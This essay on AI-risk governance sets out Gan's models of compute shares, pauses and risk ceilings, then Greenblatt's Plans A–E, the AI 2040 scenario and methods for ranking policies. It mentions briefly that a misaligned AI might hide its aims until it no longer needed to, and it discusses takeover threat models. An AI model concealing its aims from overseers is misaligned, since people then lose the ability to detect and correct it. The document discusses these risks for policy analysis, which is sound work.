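At the fitted productivity of safety research, the plan leaves a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At a lower productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk. Full speed would also be more dangerous at that productivity, so comparing 8 percent with 75 percent slightly understates the plan's benefit.

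Under the plan, customers would get no AI services for 30 months and would lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. That percentage is small only because services grow so quickly in the model. The loss is nearly twice the value of everything customers would have received in the first two years. Switching off commercial AI for that long would be much harder to get adopted than one would expect from the 13 percent figure.

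Better evidence would reduce the loss of services under the plan. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the developer would need only 7.5 months of pure safety work. It could then serve customers with 39 percent of its compute while it developed the final model. The loss would fall to 4.1 percent of services over five years, though customers would still lose about half of their services in the first two years. The risk would be about 8 percent.

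The advice to learn first seems to conflict with Bostrom's view that the best time to pause is after the dangerous system exists. Gan tests a version of Bostrom's idea with a 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety. Pausing at the start of the period lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Starting immediately remains best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of what researchers learn from early models also stops being useful for later ones. Starting at month 9.2 is then best and leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for starting immediately.

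The result shows how much early safety work can achieve if its lessons carry over to stronger models. It doesn't refute Bostrom, who expects safety work to speed up far more than threefold once the final system is available. In Gan's main scenario, the danger also ends when the final model is finished, so a pause after that point could not reduce it.

### What a modest budget buys

Even a government that would never accept a 30-month shutdown could ask customers to give up some compute. Gan assumes that the value of AI services rises with the square root of the compute used to provide them. In his main case, customers may lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the 18 months of development, or about two months' worth of services.

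This budget is enough to cut customers' share of compute from 45 to 35.2 percent and raise safety research's share from 5 to 14.8 percent. Capability research keeps its 50 percent share, so there is no delay. Customers lose more than a fifth of their compute but only 11.5 percent of its value, because the compute they lose is the least valuable to them. If the shares stay constant, the risk falls from 75 to 58 percent.

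Spending the same budget earlier lowers the risk to 51 percent. The best plan Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and reduces that share in stages, reaching the usual 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its final level, around month 15. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. If the risk at full speed is 10 percent, the approach lowers it to about 5 percent. In each case the cumulative hazard falls by almost half.

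Using the budget early is better for two reasons. Safety knowledge gained in the first month protects against nearly all the danger in the period, while knowledge gained in the last month protects against very little. Customers also lose less from an early cut, because there is less compute to share out and the models are not yet as good. Using the budget later could be better only if safety research became more than three times as productive by the end of the period.

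Larger budgets lower the risk further, with diminishing returns. The table shows how far the best plans Gan found reduce the probability of catastrophe from a starting probability of 75 percent. All the plans except those in the second column can change the shares over time.

| Service budget | Customers pay, constant shares | Customers pay, more safety early | Research also pays, customers can use all freed compute later | Research also pays, customers can never use more than 45% |
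|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 57.7% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 40.9% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 31.2% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

A budget equal to 11.5 percent of services removes 24 points of risk if the compute comes from customers and the safety work happens early. Tripling that budget removes another 15 points, and doubling it again removes only 6 more. By then customers have almost no compute left to give up, so most further risk reduction has to come from slowing capability research.

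### Should customers or capability research pay?

At the modest budget, moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety delays the final model by 0.11 months, or about three days. It also lowers the hazard 25 percent more than moving a point from customer use, because safety researchers have longer to learn before each new model arrives.

Even when research is worthwhile, customers get better models later. They also wait longer for the compute that capability research will free up once the final model is finished. How much this second delay matters depends on how much of that compute they could use.

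Gan calculates that the break-even point at the modest budget is 63.5 percent of all compute. If customers could use more than that after development ends, they lose less by giving up compute now than by waiting longer for the final model, so only they should give up compute. If they could use less, a delay hurts them less, and capability research should give up compute as well. For example, only customers should give up compute if they could later use 95 percent, which is everything except the safety share, but research should contribute if customers could never use more than their present 45 percent.

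Several things can move the threshold, and some of them matter a great deal:

- **Research's share of compute.** If capability research starts with 65 percent of compute instead of 50, losing a point slows it less, and the threshold rises to 97 percent.
- **Learning without extra compute.** If nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, the threshold is 116 percent. More safety compute then adds little, while a delay gives all the other learning more time.
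- **The value of extra services.** If the value of extra services falls off faster than the square root implies, the threshold can reach 240 percent. If it falls off more slowly, the threshold can drop to 43 percent.
- **The size of the budget.** Tripling the service budget raises the threshold to 106.5 percent.

A threshold above 95 percent means that capability research should be worthwhile regardless of how much compute customers could use later. The length of the development period barely changes the threshold, which stays between about 60 and 64 percent whether development takes 9, 18 or 36 months.

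Compute should come from capability research once research's share of it exceeds 64 percent. Gan cites accounts that the AI company Anthropic filed in 2026, which imply that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of the year went on something other than paying customers. This suggests taking compute from research, but the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so research's true share could be below 64 percent.

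With a modest budget and a research share of 50 percent, the timing of safety work matters more than which activities give up compute for it. Moving the work earlier removes almost 7 points of risk, and taking compute from research as well removes at most another 0.9. With a 65 percent research share, however, cutting research can remove a further 8.5 points. A regulator would therefore need to see a developer's compute accounts before deciding where the compute should come from.

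### Fixing the risk or fixing the dates

If a regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is, it can't set both the level of risk and the development dates in advance. Under a risk ceiling, developers slow down as much as they must to stay below it, so the length of the delay is uncertain. A rule that fixes how developers divide their compute makes the dates predictable but leaves the risk uncertain.

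Gan sets the ceiling so that it causes 12 months of delay at the fitted productivity. At half that productivity the delay grows to 25 months, and at a quarter it grows to 52 months, long after a rival would have overtaken. Fixed compute shares cause 12 months of delay in every case.

The next table shows how many percentage points each rule removes from a starting risk of 75 percent. Gan adjusts each rule in each column to use exactly 12 months of delay, except the safety floor, which uses none. Negative numbers mean the rule increases the risk.

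| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter as productive | Productivity triples by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for safety and customers | 58.6 | 15.3 | 63.2 |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 55.3 |
| Safety floor: extra safety compute taken from customers | 29.1 | 7.4 | 35.9 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| Risk ceiling, with developers slowing down when they reach it | 10.5 | −24.5 | 65.0 |
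| AI research may use only older models | 6.8 | −12.1 | 18.9 |

Rules that move compute into safety early do well in every column. The ceiling does badly when safety research is weak, because developers carry on as normal until they reach it and then spend many months with very dangerous models. The monthly hazard is lower than at full speed, but the extra months make the total risk higher.

This happens because the developer leaves compliance so late. At the fitted productivity, slowing down at the last moment leaves a 64.5 percent risk, while learning first and developing later leaves 2 percent with the same ceiling and the same 12-month delay. A monthly ceiling alone guarantees very little, since a hazard of 4.9 percent a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent risk. A regulator who sets a ceiling should therefore also specify when safety work must begin, or limit the cumulative hazard.

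The table holds the full-speed risk at 75 percent in every column. If weaker safety research also makes full-speed development more dangerous, the ceiling looks better than it does in the table. At half the fitted productivity, the risk would be 93.5 percent at full speed and 88 percent under the ceiling, though the ceiling would add almost 33 months of delay.

If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum compute shares raise the risk by 5.4 points, because developers spend longer with dangerous models. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because compute builds up during the pause and developers then move through the most dangerous stages faster. This buildup is the overhang that critics of a pause worry about. It helps only if moving through a stage twice as fast doesn't make that stage more dangerous, which the critics doubt.

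### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Fixed dates are hard to defend if early tests go much better or worse than expected. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) analyse an adaptive speed limit, under which a regulator caps how far a company may scale up a technology by each date and revises the cap as information arrives. The company pays no tax or penalty as long as it stays below the cap.

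In this model, people learn about a technology by doing, as the company scales it up, and by waiting, as side effects appear with time. Learning by doing is risky because nobody can undo the scaling, and waiting postpones the benefits. The company cares too little about harm to others, or stands to gain more than its share if the technology turns out well, and it may know more than the regulator.

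Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive speed limit gives the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows. The argument has two parts:

- Suppose the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. The regulator could then do no better than choose the path of the technology itself, so no rule can guarantee a better result than that path.
- A speed limit set along that path guarantees a result at least as good. A company with private good news can't go faster than the limit. One with private bad news may go slower, and since it worries less about harm than society does, its caution benefits society too.

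They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only rule that both has the best guarantee and would never give the regulator reason to replace it later. That would make the rule more durable, but only against the regulator changing its mind. The results also hold when waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer, as in Gan's model.

A speed limit has a practical advantage over a risk ceiling because inspectors can check how far a company has scaled up its models more easily than they can measure the monthly chance of a catastrophe. A regulator unsure how productive safety research will be could start with a low limit and raise it if the research proved effective.

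But the guarantee depends on the quality of the regulator's information. A regulator with poor tests will choose a poor path, and the theorem shows only that no other rule would guarantee more. The model also has a single company and no foreign rival, so it can't determine how much delay a country can tolerate.

### Which assumptions matter most?

The AI Futures Project's risk estimate of 75 percent is far higher than most AI researchers', but several of Gan's results don't depend on it. With a full-speed risk of 25, 10 or 5 percent, the minimum productivity is still 0.57, provided the regulator lowers the ceiling to match. The 63.5 percent threshold doesn't change either.

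The judgment that strict regulation would lower the risk to 40 percent matters more, because Gan infers safety productivity from it. If the 12-month pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, the inferred productivity would be about 30 percent lower. The best early-spending plan at the modest budget would then leave a 58 percent risk instead of a 51 percent risk. Without measurements, a regulator has no good way to tell whether the true productivity is above or below 57 percent of Gan's figure.

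Regulators need a reliable minimum for the productivity of safety research to promise that the hazard will stay below a ceiling, but not to divide a fixed compute budget. The best division is nearly the same whether safety research is strong or weak. Gan compares constant compute shares under 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten where safety work doesn't speed up capability research, the regret at the modest budget is at most 0.15 points. Regret here is the extra risk from choosing the shares in advance, compared with the best shares for the assumption that proves true.

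When safety work also advances capability, the regret can reach 5.9 points. The final model then arrives sooner than planned and customers lose less, so the regulator could have required more safety research. Such spillovers are plausible because understanding how a model works can help developers improve it. They also make rules harder to enforce, because a company could label capability research as safety work. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, but the estimate relied on rough labels from a single week.

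Spillovers affect a risk ceiling even more. If a fifth of safety compute also advances capability, a ceiling with 12 months of delay raises the risk by 24 points instead of lowering it by 10.5. Minimum compute shares still lower the risk by 58.6 points.

The most optimistic assumption is probably that the danger ends with the final model. That would be true if the model stayed under control and helped make its successors safe. In one of the 13 cases the danger continues, and the shares chosen for the modest budget leave a 99 percent risk, so a rule with little regret can still leave a catastrophe almost certain.

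### What changes with more than one developer?

The 12-month deadline represents a rival that doesn't react to what the leader does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) replaces it with a follower that does its own research and also learns from the leader's discoveries. The follower starts six months behind, and 81 percent of its progress initially comes from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

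A leader might therefore be able to pause for longer than its lead. But the 81 percent depends on the follower's characteristics, which Gan chose to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that catching up would take a year. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

When a follower is racing the leader, the risk ceiling and the rule requiring older models lower the leader's own risk but raise the risk to the world, because they delay the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up and have very capable systems of its own. Minimum compute shares spread the delay over the whole period, which is another reason to prefer them.

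Domestic competition is a separate problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each gain from finishing first but bear only part of the danger they create. When they race, development takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk. If all three had to adopt the research share that is best for them jointly, development would take 69 months and carry a 4.1 percent risk.

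Requiring each company to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, while leaving it free to race, lowers the risk only to 53.6 percent. One company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would, because its competitors slow down only partly. A government that can bind all its domestic companies could remove much more of the risk by limiting their speed as well as requiring safety work. But the 69-month schedule takes 51 months longer than the race. That is more than four times the delay that the 12-month deadline allows, so a country could follow the schedule only if its foreign rivals slowed down too.

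## Which plan fits which level of political will?

Nobody knows whether foreign rivals will agree to slow down, or how much delay companies and voters will accept. A plan that relies on a treaty is of little use to a company acting alone. If there is a treaty, a plan designed for one company's few spare months would waste most of what the treaty could offer. Some researchers therefore write a separate plan for each level of political will.

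In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out five plans, A to E. Plan A needs the most political will and Plan E the least.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI capabilities rise slowly |
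| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Secures a lead and uses it for focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Spends its lead on misalignment, then quickly hands the work over to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little or none | Uses a small share of compute to reduce the worst risks |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Anyone concerned concentrates on raising political will |

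Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, about 45 percent under Plan D and 75 percent under Plan E. Hamamoto reports in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) that Greenblatt gave about 20 percent for a later version of Plan C. On these figures, moving from Plan D to Plan C, where a company uses a few months' lead for safety, lowers the risk by about 25 percentage points. Moving from Plan C to the ten-year agreement in Plan A lowers it by another 13. This fits his advice to work mainly on Plans C and D, where company staff and leaders matter most.

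Greenblatt has since raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19 percent, close to the 20 percent for Plan C. But the Plan C figure applies to one particular scenario for how that plan might go, so the two may not be comparable.

*Ten people on the inside* argues that even under Plan D, ten thoughtful employees with a minimal budget could substantially reduce the risk from their company. Far more people who worry about catastrophe are outside such a company than inside it, so outsiders could help by doing research that the ten can use right away.

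### A ten-year agreement

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose risk estimates Gan used, turned Plan A into a detailed story, *AI 2040*. *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt wrote with five others, is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In the plan Hamamoto summarises, the US proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Chip makers and the owners of large data centres declare what they have bought and sold, and inspectors check the declarations. Within a year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute. Meanwhile, companies stop training new models but keep running existing ones. Research resumes in 2030, almost all of it in public view. AI matches top human experts in every field by 2035, and governments hold it at that level while researchers use these systems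 to work on alignment. Regulators don't let development continue towards superintelligence until 2040.

Chips built during the deal would create an overhang if it collapsed, so the plan would put each side's new data centres where the other side can threaten them. China would build in Canada and the US would build in Mongolia. If the deal failed and the US moved to seize the Chinese sites, China would destroy its own chips to stop the US from getting them. The US would do the same in Mongolia if China moved to seize its sites.

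*Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues against going even more slowly. Arms control deals tend to break down, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project with the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors might miss could also gain a decisive advantage after a little more than a decade. Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, prefers Plan A to an indefinite halt (Plan S) mainly because he sees a 35 to 40 percent chance that the deal collapses or is badly weakened within five years. If either deal fails after three years, people who followed Plan A will at least have had three years of help from better AI.

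Money is not the main obstacle to Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the initial cost of verification hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. But Plan A is unlikely even by its authors' estimates, which range from 3 to 15 percent in one of the documents published with the scenario and from 5 to 20 percent in the interview. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt the plan.

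### What the critics say

Many critics reject the premise. The journalist Timothy Lee, whom thezvi (2026) quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the scenario so implausible that he doesn't know where to start. Anyone who shares his view should oppose the plan, as thezvi accepts, because it would impose burdens without any benefit. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, can't tell which side is right. He suggests that both sides agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make them more open to a slowdown. The idea is sensible, but thezvi doubts that people would keep to the agreement, since AI developers have already rushed past several supposed red lines.

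Other objections are political. Some of the critics thezvi cites think China would never accept a deal that keeps it behind the US, and that the US would never accept a deal without that condition. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that a US government that really believed in superintelligence would probably take over the AI companies before negotiating with China. The writer Ramez Naam thinks the controls on compute and research would be authoritarian whatever their intent.

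Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks Plan A is too risky. He expects people who use AI to help with alignment research to converge on wrong answers and then press ahead. He thinks Plan A is most likely to succeed by producing evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to a complete halt.

The political objections matter least to the recommendation, because the authors already accept that success is unlikely. Soares's objection is more damaging because, if he is right, the plan would fail even with all the political will it needs.

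Greenblatt argues that Plan A is worth pushing for partly because an incomplete version would still help. He thinks verification and strong transparency would help a lot even if governments did the rest badly. The authors fear that an incomplete version of their own Plan B would do harm. Under that plan, the US sabotages China's AI programme to widen its lead, then uses the lead to slow down and work on safety. A government could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown, which would combine the dangers of a race with early conflict. A partly successful campaign for Plan B could therefore be worse than no campaign, whereas one for Plan A could still make the world safer. Nobody has tested either claim, and Greenblatt is judging his own team's work.

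### Is anything short of a halt acceptable?

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who both work at MIRI, also start from several possible futures, but they conclude that only one is acceptable. They rate four dangers in each of four scenarios. One of these dangers is "lock-in", in which harmful values or an authoritarian regime become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
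|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt: countries build the means to stop AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project: the government races for control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch: companies race with little regulation, much as now | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage: rivals hold each other back by threatening to interfere | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

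Barnett and Scher favour first building an off switch, meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to halt AI development. Even people who oppose a halt today might want governments to be able to impose one in an emergency. A halt could last decades, and Barnett and Scher admit that it is hard to carry out and not a complete strategy.

A policymaker who can't get a halt still has to choose among the other scenarios, and calling them all unacceptable doesn't help. The ratings help a little, because they give the threat of sabotage a lower risk of losing control than the light-touch scenario but a higher risk of war. Barnett and Scher also list research questions for every scenario, including how to move from a worse one to a better one, so in practice they do plan for weak political will.

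### Adding up the levels

Someone who doesn't know which level of will to expect can still estimate the overall risk:

overall risk = sum over all levels of (chance of that level × risk at that level)

The next table uses Lifland's estimates of takeover risk, which Hamamoto reproduces. Its plan letters don't exactly match Greenblatt's. Plan B here means sabotage, and C+ is a new plan in which domestic regulation gains at least two months.

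| Plan | Takeover risk | Authors' range for its likelihood | Illustrative likelihood | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 28% | 3–15% | 10% | 2.8 points |
| B: sabotage | 50% | 8–15% | 10% | 5.0 |
| C+: domestic regulation | 55% | 8–25% | 15% | 8.3 |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead | 60% | 10–20% | 15% | 9.0 |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 75% | 25–50% | 40% | 30.0 |
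| Anything else, including a halt | 50% (invented) | – | 10% | 5.0 |

The illustrative likelihoods are invented too, though those for the named plans all fall within the authors' ranges. They give an overall risk of about 60 percent, half of it from Plan D.

Campaigns can lower the total by making stronger political will more likely, and researchers can lower it by improving the plan for when will is weak.

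gain from raising will = probability moved × (risk at weak level − risk at strong level)

gain from a better weak plan = chance of weak level × fall in its risk

Suppose a campaign shifts 4 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A. The risk is 47 points lower under Plan A, so the campaign lowers the overall risk by 0.04 × 47, or about 1.9 points. A research programme that cuts the risk under Plan D from 75 to 70 percent lowers the overall risk by 2 points, which is the 0.40 probability of Plan D times 5. The two efforts are about equally good, even though the research helps only if the world ends up in a race. If the campaign only shifts those 4 points from Plan D to Plan C, it lowers the overall risk by just 0.6 points, and the research is much better.

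The more hopeless a race looks, the more reason there is to prevent it, so people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about this comparison. Greenblatt thinks Plan D is 28 percent likely. With his newer risk estimates, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A does as much good as cutting Plan D's risk by 0.9 points. With Lifland's figures, which include a 25 percent chance of Plan D, the same shift is worth a cut of 1.9 points. Kokotajlo sees a 90 percent risk under Plan D and thinks it 30 percent likely, which makes the shift worth a cut of at least 2 points.

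These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of campaigning for Plan A. A world whose leaders agree to the plan is likely to have more competent leaders, or clearer evidence of danger, than a world that races. Some of the 47-point gap comes from those differences, so a campaign that barely gets the plan adopted wouldn't gain all of it.

The sum also includes only the risk of takeover, and by that measure sabotage looks slightly better than domestic regulation. But Lifland gives both the same 25 percent chance of leading to a great future, presumably because sabotage adds other dangers such as war. A campaign that spreads alarm about both AI and China could make Plan B more likely.

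### Measures that help at several levels

*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the donor Open Philanthropy, covers alignment research, standards and monitoring, AI companies that are both successful and careful, and information security. Karnofsky thinks work on any of these can improve the odds of avoiding catastrophe, and that no one needs much more of a plan than this for now.

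He can be relaxed about this because he sees a fair chance of success even with little extra effort. He thinks aligning AI of roughly human ability might be easy, though it might also be extremely hard. If it is easy, the risk under Plan D is much lower than 75 percent, and raising political will achieves less. Barnett and Scher, by contrast, think every path without a halt is likely to fail, so improving the plan for a race would achieve little. Much of the disagreement about where to direct effort comes from disagreement about how hard alignment is.

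*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* gives another reason to want measures that don't all depend on the same thing. It lists eight conditions that must hold for Google's April 2025 safety plan to work. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding (an invented figure), there would be only a 43 percent chance that all eight held. The essay calls for overlapping plans, so that one can work where another fails, and describes Barnett and Scher's plan as the broadest yet published.

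Writing one plan for each level of political will doesn't provide a backup if a plan fails, because only one level will come about and the plans for the other levels won't help. A company in Plan D needs several safeguards that fail for different reasons. Information security is a good candidate because it is useful both in a race and under a treaty.

### Should people plan for weak will or try to strengthen it?

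Greenblatt's advice is based on the likelihood that political will stays weak. Some campaigners reply that the bottleneck is political will rather than research, because companies and governments already neglect safeguards that exist. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gives its highest score, 35 percent, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every best practice found anywhere in the industry would score 59 percent. The US government's AI Action Plan mentioned screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to build a biological weapon, but screening is still not mandatory. Based on figures from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

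The campaigners also complain that Greenblatt treats political will as fixed, when people could be working to change it. This is a fair criticism of some uses of his plans, but the likelihoods in the sum can change as well as the risks, so anyone who uses it can include the value of changing the likelihoods.

Unused safeguards are weaker evidence for campaigning than they first appear. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris thinks that about 40 known measures, none of them very hard, would probably remove much of the misalignment problem, but he has become much more pessimistic that companies have the time or appetite for many of them. This is a reason to lobby for a law that requires all 40, but it is also a reason to help ten employees carry out the best five.

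The right plan, like feasibility, depends on who is acting. Greenblatt's advice relies on what company staff and leaders can do, so a policymaker who followed it would neglect what policymakers are best placed to change.

Preparation for strong political will also has to start while will is weak. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. Because Plan A is unlikely, lowering its risk by another point reduces overall risk in the table by only a tenth of a point. But without verification, Plan A may not be available at all, in which case the benefit of the whole 47-point gap would be lost.

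### What evidence would settle the dispute?

One useful test would be to build a free, ready-to-use version of a safeguard that companies neglect and see who adopts it. If many companies do, the obstacle was the effort or expense of building it, and outside researchers can do a lot of good even in a race. If hardly any do, the campaigners are right that only pressure or law will change what companies do.

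Evidence about campaigns is also thin. About 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023, but nobody knows how much of that rise campaigners caused or whether it will affect votes. An advocacy group could brief a randomly chosen half of the legislators on its list and compare which bills the two halves sponsor over the next year. That would give a rough estimate of how much a campaign can change a policy's chances, which is the biggest gap in the comparison.

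The gap between strong and weak plans depends on how much a few months of safety work can achieve. Researchers could test this by planting hidden flaws in a model and timing how long a separate team takes to find and fix them. If it takes only weeks, the few months in Plan C are worth a lot and a ten-year agreement adds less. Kokotajlo warns that a capable misaligned AI might conceal its aims until it no longer needed to. Planted flaws may be much easier to find than concealed aims, so quick fixes in the test should only partly reduce the estimated gap.

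## How can options be ranked when their effects are disputed?

Lawmakers will have to choose AI policies before researchers agree on how hard alignment is. A strict law could prevent a catastrophe if alignment is hard, but it will add little safety if alignment is easy, because developers will probably manage it without much pressure. Strict laws are also the least likely to pass.

Suppose a lawmaker has time to push for one bill and gets nothing if it fails. The figures are invented and separate from those in the earlier example of the halt, the licensing rule and the reporting duty. The chance of adoption includes the chance that the bill is enforced and lasts.

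| Option | Chance of adoption | Cut in risk if adopted, alignment easy | Cut in risk if adopted, alignment hard | Expected cut, easy | Expected cut, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 2 pp | 40 pp | 0.1 pp | 2.0 pp |
| Moderate | 40% | 2 pp | 4 pp | 0.8 pp | 1.6 pp |
| Modest | 90% | 1 pp | 1 pp | 0.9 pp | 0.9 pp |

The last two columns show each cut multiplied by the chance of adoption. The modest option ranks first if alignment is easy, and the strict option ranks first if alignment is hard. The moderate option ranks second in both cases.

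### Expected value

If *p* is the chance that alignment is hard, the expected cuts in percentage points are:

- strict: 0.1 + 1.9p
- moderate: 0.8 + 0.8p
- modest: 0.9

The modest option is best if *p* is below 12.5 percent, the moderate one if *p* is between 12.5 and about 64 percent, and the strict one if *p* is higher. The lawmaker therefore doesn't need an exact figure. Two advisers who put *p* at 20 and 60 percent disagree widely about AI, but both should back the moderate option. At 30 percent, which the next few examples use, the expected cuts are 0.9 points for the modest option, 1.04 for the moderate one and 0.67 for the strict one.

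This calculation assumes that a bill is equally likely to pass whether alignment is easy or hard. That could be wrong, because hard alignment might cause frightening accidents that win votes for a strict law. If the strict option had a 10 percent chance of passing in the hard case, it would be worth 4 points there and would be the best choice once *p* passed 23 percent instead of 64. But AI systems that hid their aims would give no such warning.

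### Spending a fixed budget

The calculation also leaves out the staff time each bill takes. Suppose the lawmaker can work on several bills at once and their effects add up. The strict bill takes eight weeks, the moderate one five and the modest one two. Dividing each bill's expected cut by its weeks gives 0.08 points a week for the strict bill, 0.21 for the moderate one and 0.45 for the modest one. With seven weeks available, the lawmaker should pursue the modest and moderate bills, for a total expected cut of 1.94 points.

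Working down such a list can go wrong when the items are large compared with the budget. With only five weeks, the lawmaker would start with the modest bill, have too little time left for the moderate one, and end up with 0.9 points. Spending all five weeks on the moderate bill would give 1.04. The reliable method is to compare whole packages that fit the budget.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the British government's manual for comparing projects, recommends cost-effectiveness analysis when officials can't put a price on the main benefits, or when the options are different ways of delivering the same thing, such as measures that all lower the same risk. But HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* says the department doesn't simply rank projects with different objectives by benefit-cost ratio when it allocates money. The same caution applies if one AI bill also protects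 privacy and another also limits the power of a few companies.

Political effort is harder to budget than money. A bill can cost little and still use up most of a committee's hours, and extra money can't add a seat to the committee. A lawmaker who is short of both has to check each package against both limits, because a single ratio can't show whether the package fits within both.

Some measures do little unless they are adopted together. Suppose one bill creates a register of AI chips and another hires inspectors. Either alone would cut risk by only 0.1 points, because the inspectors need the register to know where to look, and nobody would check the register without them. Together they would cut it by 3 points. Each bill takes a week of work and has a 50 percent chance of passing.

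| How the lawmaker treats the two measures | Expected cut per week |
|---|---|
| Assesses each bill as if the other didn't exist | 0.05 pp |
| Pursues both as separate bills | 0.40 pp |
| Combines them in one bill with a 40% chance | 0.60 pp |

Each of the two measures ranks below the strict option when assessed alone, but together in a single bill they rank above everything else on the list. Two separate bills do worse because, if their chances of passing are independent, both pass only a quarter of the time. Analysts can't check every combination, since 31 measures can form more than 2 billion packages, so they have to start with measures that someone has reason to think depend on each other.

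### Weighted scoring

Governments usually care about several things besides risk, such as civil liberties and the cost to companies. A common way to combine them is to score each option on each criterion, multiply the scores by weights and add up the results.

The weights are easy to get wrong. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the Green Book, gives the example of buying a family car. Safety is very important, but if all the cars are about equally safe, safety should have a low weight because it can't help the buyer choose between them. The supplement recommends "swing weights", which reflect how much the gap between the best and worst options on a criterion matters.

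Even when weights are chosen carefully, a small change in them can reverse a ranking. In the supplement's worked example, option A beats option C by 85 points to 78.5. Raising the weight on one criterion from 50 to 60 percent, and lowering two others to compensate, puts C ahead by half a point. The ranking is also sensitive to the scores, which appear to contain an error. An earlier table gives C a score of 40 on the first criterion, but the calculation uses 80. With a score of 40, C would remain well behind A under the new weights.

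HM Treasury advises against simple weighting and scoring, which it believes lacks an objective basis. It accepts the swing-weighted version only for narrowing a long list of options to a short one. Officials then compare the shortlisted options by their costs and benefits, or by cost-effectiveness.

The three bills show a more basic problem. Suppose an analyst scores each from 0 to 100 on two criteria: how much it would cut risk if adopted (averaged over the easy and hard cases) and how likely it is to be adopted.

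| Option | Score for cut in risk | Score for chance of adoption | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Moderate | 13 | 41 | 27 |
| Modest | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The moderate option comes last, even though it has the largest expected cut in risk of the three. No choice of weights can put it first, because its total never exceeds 41 and one of the others always gets at least 50. Adding the scores is wrong here because a bill with no chance of passing does no good, however much it would achieve if passed. The supplement requires criteria to be independent of each other and warns analysts to watch for experts who answer "it depends". These criteria don't meet that requirement, because the value of a large cut in risk depends on whether anyone will adopt the policy.

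### Counting feasibility twice

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and count feasibility twice. Suppose someone correctly multiplies each option's cut in risk by the option's chance of adoption, then discounts the result again because some of the bills are politically difficult. If the second discount is the same percentage as the first, the hard-case figures fall from 2.0, 1.6 and 0.9 points to 0.1, 0.64 and 0.81, which makes the modest option look best even when alignment is hard.

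Weak enforcement can be counted twice without anyone noticing. Experts may already allow for it when they rate a law's "effectiveness", and the chance of adoption may cover it again. The safest approach is to estimate how much a measure would reduce risk if it were adopted, enforced and kept, then estimate separately how likely that is, and apply that likelihood only once.

The calculation can include both an option's low chance of success and the effort it requires. For example, if the strict bill has a 5 percent chance of passing after eight weeks of work, lowering the 5 percent further because eight weeks is a lot of work would mistakenly count the effort twice.

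### How much do the weights matter in practice?

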